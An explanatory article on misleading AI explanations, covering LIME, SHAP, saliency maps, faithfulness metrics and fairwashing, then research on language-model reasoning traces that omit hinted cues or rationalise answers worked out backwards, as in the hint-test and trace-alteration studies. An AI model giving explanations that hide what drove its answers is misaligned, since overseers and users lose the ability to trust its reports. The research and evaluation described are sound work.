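# Misleading, unfaithful and manipulated AI explanations and their effects on users

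## What AI explanations are and what makes one misleading

An AI explanation is meant to show a person why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank may attach one to a loan refusal. A diagnostic program may colour the part of a scan that most raised its estimate of disease, and a chatbot may print several paragraphs of reasoning above its answer. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops and tests such explanations. It exists because most current systems are opaque. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside them, and nobody can read the reasons for a single decision directly from those numbers.

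Developers use AI explanations to find faults, people affected by a decision may use them to contest it or learn what to change, and professionals use them to decide whether to follow AI advice. All of these uses depend on the explanation describing what the system did. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that users usually cannot verify this. An explanation misleads when it leaves its reader with a false belief about what produced the output, even if every statement in it is true.

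### One loan, five kinds of explanation

A toy lending model starts from the applicant's yearly income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 20 if the applicant lives in one of several listed postcodes, and approves the loan if 25 or more remains. The lender does not disclose the postcode rule. Anna earns £30,000 and lives in a listed postcode, so her score is 10 and the lender refuses her. She would have scored 30 and got the loan if she had lived in an unlisted postcode. Anyone who can see the formula can tell that the postcode rule caused the refusal. Real credit models have far more inputs and no formula this easy to read, which is why lenders need explanation methods.

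Anna might receive a *feature attribution*, which scores or highlights parts of the input by how much each contributed to the output. An accurate one would show that her income alone put her 5 points above the bar and that her postcode lowered her to 15 points below it. Attributions are usually *post-hoc*, meaning that somebody applies a separate method to a finished model instead of reading the reasons off the model's own structure. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts more than 110 explanation methods for language systems into five families, four of them post-hoc.

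Or she might see a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one and shown in its place, often as a short rule. "We approve incomes of £25,000 and above" would be a surrogate for the toy model.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for another outcome to follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. The same figures hold for Anna, since 45 minus 20 is exactly 25. They define a counterfactual as giving the actual values of some variables, alternative values that ideally differ as little as possible, and the different result that would follow if everything else stayed the same. They wanted to give people something they could act on without the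 lender having to open up the model. But they also accept that several counterfactuals can hold at once. Anna's refusal has at least two, £15,000 more income or another address, and the lender chooses which one to send.

Language models add two more kinds of explanation. Suppose the lender gives its applications to a language model whose decisions follow the same pattern as the formula. A *self-explanation* is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer, and a *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text it writes before the final answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that some systems predict first and then generate a justification from the question and the answer together, whereas a model that writes a trace produces its answer with the trace as part of its input. A trace may therefore influence the answer, but a justification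 written afterwards cannot.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues against reading either text as introspection, because a model generates its explanation by the same process that yields its predictions, without access to information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer being explained. Many users never see the trace itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

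### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction the field usually uses between faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warned that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

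"Your income is too low" is a plausible explanation of why Anna was refused a loan, because lenders do look at income. It is unfaithful because her income would have been high enough if she had lived across the road. "Your postcode lowered your score by 20 points" is faithful, but less plausible to some readers. A loan officer who assumes that the bank would never penalise applicants for their postcode might take it for a software error.

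*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate gives the same outputs as the model it imitates. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of them from the listed postcodes, and five of those 20 earn at least £25,000 but less than £45,000. The rule "approve from £25,000" then agrees with the model on 95 of the 100 applicants, which is a high score, but all five misses are people who, like Anna, lost the loan because of their postcode. A worse rule could score higher. If everyone in the listed postcodes, and nobody else, banks at one particular branch, then a rule that deducts 20 points for that branch matches the model on all 100 applicants, but it gives the branch as the reason when the branch is not one of the model's inputs.

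An explanation can also be right about one decision but mispredict others. The rule "refuse the listed postcodes, approve everyone else" gives the true reason for Anna's refusal, but it mispredicts the model's decisions on poor applicants from other postcodes and well-paid applicants from the listed ones. If 23 of the 100 applicants fall into these two groups, the rule's fidelity is 77%. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers commonly assume an explanation is unfaithful if it yields any decision different from the model's, which would make this rule unfaithful. They do not think this strict standard is productive, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. On that graded view, the rule explains Anna's case well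 but many others poorly.

An explanation can also have fidelity without plausibility, or the reverse. The branch rule matches every decision, but most applicants would find it absurd. "We lend to people with steady savings habits" sounds sensible and might match the decisions no better than chance.

Two problems affect nearly all the research on faithfulness. First, people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Second, measures of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Calling an explanation faithful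 therefore means that it is faithful by a particular measure. They consider the general requirement incomplete but not empty, and argue that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice by the setting, for instance by the purpose of a notice refusing someone a loan.

### Right answers and faithful explanations

Faithfulness is about whether an explanation matches how the model works, which is separate from whether the model's answer is right about the world. Studies often merge the two, and a lending example shows what is lost when they do. In this example, refusing a loan is right if the applicant would have defaulted and wrong if the applicant would have repaid.

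| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Ben earns £18,000 and lives outside the list. The lender refuses him and gives his income as the reason. He would have defaulted. | Carla earns £30,000 and lives inside the list. The lender refuses her and gives her income as the reason. She would have defaulted. |
| **Wrong answer** | Anna would have repaid. The lender refuses her and tells her that her postcode cost her 20 points. | Anna would have repaid. The lender refuses her and tells her that her income is too low. |

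A faithful explanation of a wrong answer is useful because it gives Anna grounds for a complaint. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise note that a language model's wrong prediction can come with an accurate account of what led to it, and that a convincing account can miss what actually influenced the prediction. Carla's case is the easiest to overlook, because an auditor who checks only whether refused applicants were bad risks will find nothing wrong.

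The merging often happens when researchers score explanations by whether they help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing and would make better decisions with this system than without it, although none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. Better decisions are therefore a real benefit but not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

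Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no matter how reliable a model is or how faithful its explanation, the two together do not show that the model works as the world works. Even in Ben's case, the lender's model may predict defaults well, and income may truly drive its score, but something that tends to accompany low income, such as insecure work, may cause the defaults instead. Finding out requires evidence from outside the model.

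### How an explanation comes to mislead

Some misleading explanations are approximation errors. For example, an analyst who asks for the shortest rule that fits the toy model gets "approve from £25,000" and publishes it in good faith, reporting its 95% fidelity.

Other explanations mislead by omission. The letter that tells Anna she would have succeeded at £45,000 is true, but she will naturally conclude that her income was the problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank advises a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She is likely to assume that a higher balance would also be enough and that the advice will still hold in two years. She may also assume that people in similar circumstances would get similar advice. None of this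 follows, because a counterfactual applies only to a single combination of values. If the model is complicated enough, all three assumptions can fail even though the explanation is formally correct, and she cannot know what kind of model the bank uses. Ben, who was told that £25,000 would be enough, could likewise get a better job, move into a listed postcode to be near it, and fail again.

An explanation can also be empty. "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" has the form of a reason but adds no information. Researchers call this a *placebic explanation*. A *bogus explanation* has plenty of content, but none of it is connected to how the prediction came about. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) proposed the term in *My, my, how can I resist you?* for explanations that are plausible but have zero faithfulness. To make some, they picked a random line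 from the lyrics of a Eurovision song and had ChatGPT explain why that line marked the song as a winner or a loser.

Finally, someone may falsify the explanation on purpose. A lender who knows about the postcode rule could publish an income-only rule to make the model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments on credit, college admission and reoffending in which an unfaithful explanation hid a model's use of features such as race and gender.

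The cause of a misleading explanation does not always show whether anyone intended to mislead. The same £45,000 letter might come from software that, by default, searches only for changes an applicant could make without moving house, or from a manager who wanted to hide the postcodes. Writers on interface design therefore distinguish an *explainability pitfall*, a harm that the designers did not intend, from a *dark pattern*, a deliberate trick. Intent here means that of the people who build and deploy a system, and a language model can generate a false reason for its answer without anyone having planned it. Anna is equally misinformed whether or not anyone meant to mislead her, but the difference matters to whoever has to choose between ordering a repair and imposing a penalty.

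### Trust, reliance and the ability to tell right from wrong

An explanation's effects on its readers need to be measured separately from its flaws. *Trust* is what users feel or report about a system, and *reliance* is what they do with its advice. A tired loan officer may follow a model despite distrusting it. In the Eurovision experiment, people who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions than people who saw none, but they reported more trust in it. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so the finding is fragile, but it is a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as a measure of behaviour.

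Understanding is different again, and is usually tested by *forward simulation*, in which people predict a model's output from the input and the explanation. Baer and colleagues, for example, gave participants 20 practice rounds with feedback on the AI's decisions, then 20 test rounds without feedback. People can do well on such a test without understanding the whole model. In the toy model, someone who had learned only the income rule would predict 95 of the 100 loan decisions correctly without suspecting that the model also used postcodes.

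For misplaced trust, Palod and colleagues define the *false trust rate*, the share of the answers a user judged correct that were in fact wrong:

false trust rate = (answers judged correct but actually wrong) / (all answers judged correct)

The measure is easy to grasp, but it mixes together how well people discriminate, how readily they say yes, and how often the AI is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, keeps these apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by counting it as a hit when someone follows correct advice and as a false alarm when someone follows incorrect advice. *Sensitivity*, the ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart, is

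d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where both quantities are rates and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means that the person cannot tell good advice from bad. *Response bias*, the inclination to accept advice whatever its quality, is c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. Negative values mean a leaning towards acceptance, positive values a leaning towards rejection.

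Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 of the model's decisions, of which 100 are right and 100 wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Her d' is 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51, and her bias is zero. With explanations, she accepts 80 of the right ones and 63 of the wrong ones. Her d' is 0.842 − 0.332, still about 0.51, but her bias is now −0.59. The explanations have made her more willing to accept the model's decisions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A researcher who counted only the correct decisions she accepted would report an improvement from 60 to 80.

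Her false trust rate rises from 40% to 44% (63 out of 143). If the model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and her habits stay the same, she accepts 720 right decisions and 63 wrong ones. Her false trust rate then drops to 8%, although she is no better at spotting errors. Palod and colleagues made exactly half of the AI answers in their experiment wrong, so their rates can be used to compare types of explanation under that condition, but they can't be used to predict false trust in a system that errs less often.

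The same calculation can also measure whether people can tell unfaithful explanations from faithful ones. Flagging an unfaithful explanation counts as a hit, and flagging a faithful one counts as a false alarm. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers adjust them slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, adds half a case to the count and one to the total. With that adjustment and equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations, a reader who flags every explanation has a sensitivity of zero, even though they catch all the unfaithful ones.

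## How feature attributions misdescribe a model by accident

A feature attribution can misdescribe a model even when nobody intends to mislead. In their general form, the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, treat the model as a closed box. They alter the input, record how the output changes, and turn those changes into one score per feature. This requires choosing settings and accepting approximations, and the people who read the scores are seldom told about either.

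### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single case. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can read, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
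4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of terms to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, the explanation is the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model, x is the original case, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists the parts that the copy keeps. D measures distance, σ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and Ω penalises long formulas.

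LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist posts.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that a linear formula may fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. The features chosen for the explanation can also leave out whatever mattered. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", it is responding to the tint of the whole image, which a list of patches cannot show.

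The width σ matters just as much. Suppose Anna earns £30,000 and lives in a listed postcode, and the neighbourhood has a hard cut-off to keep the arithmetic simple. If LIME samples only incomes between £25,000 and £35,000, the model refuses every neighbour in a listed postcode and approves all the others, so LIME attributes the decision entirely to postcode. If the incomes are instead spread evenly from £0 to £60,000, with half the neighbours in listed postcodes, an extra £20,000 of income adds 0.43 to the chance of approval in the fitted formula, and leaving the listed postcodes adds only 0.33. Both formulas are the best linear fit to their own neighbourhood, but Anna would draw opposite conclusions from them.

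LIME's scores also vary by chance, because step 2 is random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME changed its scores at least as much as sorting a numerical feature into five or more bins did. The order of the features barely changed, so the noise mostly affected the size of the scores.

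### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time and noting how far each one moves the expected prediction. The size of each move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

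φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes feature i. There are n features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores that meet this condition and two others. One of those two is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

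The theorem covers the exact values, which software can rarely compute. Twenty features already form more than a million coalitions, so general-purpose versions sample only some of them. A harder problem is that most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so the software has to fill in the missing features to obtain v(S). Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by filling them in with values that typically accompany the known ones. Because those values are difficult to estimate, they offered a shortcut that treats the features as independent, and a further one that treats the model as linear.

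*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can give two models identical attributions even when, near an applicant, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Somebody who has only the attribution, even an exact SHAP value, can do no better than guess whether a pay rise would help.

### When two inputs move together

Suppose another lender's model uses only income, approving high earners and refusing low earners. Of every 100 applicants, 45 are high earners who have worked for ten years, 45 are low earners who have just started work, 5 are high earners who have just started, and 5 are low earners who have worked for ten years. The surrogate "approve anyone with ten years in work" matches 90 of the 100 decisions, even though, like the bank-branch rule, it relies on something the model doesn't use. About one in eight batches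 of 20 applicants will contain none of the applicants it gets wrong. On such a batch, the surrogate and the correct rule both fit perfectly, so the fitting software has no basis for choosing between them.

SHAP runs into the same correlation when it fills in missing features. Dina earns a lot and has ten years in work. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the two ways of filling in give these expected outputs:

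| Known about Dina | Filling in values that usually go together | Treating the features as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Years in work | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Her approval is 0.5 above the average. With the left-hand column, years in work gets ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2 of that and income gets 0.3. With the right-hand column, income gets 0.5 and years in work gets 0.

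Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the independent version, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation, is the correct way to represent dropping a feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds uses for both versions. The independent version is true to the model, but the other recovered more of the truly relevant features when the aim was scientific discovery and the model used only a few of them. The independent version is therefore the better choice for finding out what the lender's model does. However, it runs the model on combinations such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in work, and *shapr* (2025) points out that a model's output on implausible combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance.

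Correlation also makes explanations unstable when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining and rank every feature. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change when the model does. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and SHAP can rank income first after about half of 20 retrainings and the debt ratio first after the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties where no order is justified.

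Each of those flipping rankings may be faithful to its own model, but a reader would be wrong to take one as a fact about the lender's policy or about borrowers. Changing the type of model can also change which features rank highest. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features.

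### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a picture in which brightness or colour marks the pixels that mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have developed many variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner outlines. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the real image therefore scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

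In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that people were choosing among saliency methods by how good the maps looked, and proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains the same network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned.

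Gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately.

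*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) weakened these verdicts by questioning the test images. If a picture contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so its map will match the trained network's for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. One task paired a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, and its maps highlighted the correct half of the image.

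In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized how the sanity check is scored. Pure noise does very well, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. But a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers remain intact and whatever they ignore stays irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation, which had failed the sanity check, clearly outperformed several gradient methods.

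The critics argue that a method can fail the check for reasons other than ignoring the model, and that passing it proves little. None of them defends maps that do ignore the model. Researchers still run the check but give it less weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, uses it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods contradict each other about the same prediction. They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data. On a neural network trained to predict defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. On news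 articles, most pairs agreed on the word in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions.

The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

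*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds the same pattern in credit scoring. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A lender that has to give one main reason for a refusal would give a different reason depending on which method it used.

Two methods can disagree without either being in error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to choices that differ between methods, such as what the absence of a feature means and what the prediction is compared with. In their view, asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question. For example, when a linear model scores an applicant with exactly average income, the gradient gives income its full weight because a pay rise would change the score, while SHAP gives it zero because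 the applicant's income does not differ from the average. Both results are accurate, but an applicant shown a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell from the label which of these it measures. A provider could also take advantage of the choice between methods by picking the most convenient one, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) warn in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*.

### Scoring faithfulness

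Researchers have tried to settle such disputes with numerical scores. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked features one after another with a neutral value, called the baseline, and gives the attribution a better score if the model's output drops quickly. An insertion test starts from an input containing only baseline values and restores the top-ranked features first, giving a better score if the output rises quickly.

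The result of a test that removes features depends on the baseline, meaning the values that replace them. For example, a model might score a case as 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting b to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3, so an attribution that ranks b first does best. If the tester instead reduces each feature by 1, the score falls by 3 for a and 1 for b, so an attribution that ranks a first does best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that linear models have this problem in general, with zeros favouring one group of methods and random noise another. They also found it when they ran more than 15 methods on an image classifier. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the model had seen in training. None of the existing baselines they tested both removed the information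 and kept the image realistic.

Scores can conflict even when everyone agrees on how to remove a feature. Shanklin and colleagues compare *sufficiency*, which measures whether the highlighted features alone would preserve the output, with *comprehensiveness*, which measures whether the output would be lost without them. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a good salary and a permanent job, or with large savings and a guarantor. Farid has all four. "Salary and job" is sufficient for his approval, but he would get the loan without them. "Salary and savings" would not be enough alone, but he would be refused if both were removed. The first explanation therefore scores higher on sufficiency, and the second on comprehensiveness.

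Retraining tests avoid feeding strange inputs to the original model. The tester removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy falls. Krishna and colleagues point out that outsiders often lack the access this requires. The new model also isn't the one the attribution described. If Dina's lender removed income and retrained, the new model could use years in work and still reproduce 90% of the decisions. The test would make income look almost unnecessary, even though the original model used only income.

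Recent comparisons suggest that faithfulness scores overlap only in part, and not enough for one to replace another. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found moderate correlations among some faithfulness metrics, but two metrics did not correlate with any of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and tested those on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the resulting rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with one established faithfulness score and 0.43 with another.

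Overlap scores measure how much of the attribution falls inside the region that truly drove the output, so they assume that this region is known. For a real trained network nobody knows it in advance, so researchers build artificial data. Testers can also remove a feature from such data without distorting the rest of the input, according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026). *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on cluttered backgrounds that carry no information about the label, so that an accurate model has to use the shape. Baer and colleagues caution that even a highly accurate model may not do so. The assumption is weaker still for ordinary photographs, where a map that highlights the branch under a bird may be wrong, or may correctly describe a model that recognises birds by the branches they perch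 on.

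## How language models leave out what drove their answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from all the text so far. When a user asks why it gave an answer, that text includes the answer and the request for a reason. The model generates a likely continuation of that text as its explanation, which need not match the computation that produced the answer.

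A language model can leave out part of its method even when explaining a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the model did ordinary addition, and part worked like a lookup table for pairs of numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but did not mention the lookup table.

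A reasoning trace is more likely than an explanation written after the answer to describe what happened, because it can influence the answer. But the answer may not depend on the trace, even when the trace comes first. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like a derivation, but internal measurements showed that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

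Such measurements require access to a model's internals, so most tests of explanations involve changing the model's input and observing its output.

### The hint test

The commonest test plants a cue and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to one particular option, usually a wrong one.
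3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, as described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The ordering never appeared in their explanations, which instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

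*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the test to models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The widest comparison so far is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, on 498 exam questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7% over all 10,276 switched answers. They also varied with the cue:

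| What the cue told the model | Switched answers whose trace relied on the cue |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody broke into the answer key and found this option | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to mention cues that appeal to authority or consistency. Young had expected them to leave out subtler cues, such as the data tag, most often. One possible reason for the result is that safety training encourages models to write about rule-breaking when they encounter it, but the experiment did not test this.

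These percentages cover only the cases in which a cue changed the model's answer, so they don't measure how many of its traces are faithful overall. Seed-1.6-Flash switched to the suggested answer in 612 cases, and 243 of those traces (39.7%) relied on the cue. A model with a higher percentage can still have more switched answers whose traces don't rely on the cue. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, but it switched 1,308 times on the same questions, which left 415 such answers, compared with 369 for Seed-1.6-Flash.

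The test also doesn't penalize false alarms. A model whose traces listed every cue as an influence, including cues that had no effect, would score 100%. The score is only a hit rate, so it cannot show whether a model's explanations distinguish cues that affected its answers from cues that didn't.

### What counts as mentioning the cue

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's. This difference does not show that the model's traces improved, because Young's cues were more explicit, the two judges applied different criteria, and the provider may have updated the model between the experiments.

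Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces for faithfulness in three ways and got different rates. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to review the traces that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave 69.7%.

Suppose a trace notes that a professor favours option B, then works through the chemistry and arrives at B. A phrase search passes the trace because it mentions the professor, but a judge who asks whether the argument relied on the professor may fail it. On the professor cue, the search plus panel passed 97.3% of traces and Sonnet passed 53.9%. Sonnet failed 883 traces that the combined method passed, and the reverse happened only twice.

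The ranking of models changed with the judge, although *Lie to Me* describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search plus panel and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young did not check any of the methods against human labels, so there is no independent reason to prefer one ranking over another.

Even a perfect judge could not settle how serious an omission is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words is a compressed account, so leaving out a cue may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also accept that a trace need not report every internal step, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. A cue that reversed the answer seems to be one of those factors. But if two options were almost level, a slight nudge could reverse the answer even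 though the reasons in the trace provided most of the support for it. The hint test does not distinguish this case from one in which the trace is entirely a rationalisation.

Planted cues are also unusual, and traces may be more faithful in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful traces on naturally worded factual comparisons and maths problems, without manipulating the prompt. It found some, but they were rare, and it describes most traces as faithful and informative. It recommends using traces to spot unreliable answers but not to certify good ones.

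### Altering the trace

If an answer depends on a trace, damaging the trace should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

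The researchers also planted mistakes in the traces. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the error and got 6%, which was not among the options. It then picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so in that case it clearly used what the trace contained.

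Replacing the traces with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which suggests that extra computation before answering does not alone explain why the traces helped. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit probably did not come from information in the exact wording that a human reader would miss.

Lanham and colleagues caution that testing whether an answer depends on the trace does not show whether the trace is faithful. A model may decide first and then write down its real reason, or it may use a trace that still leaves out something important. The hint test checks whether the trace mentions the professor, while the alteration tests check whether the trace affects the answer, so a trace can pass either test and fail the other.

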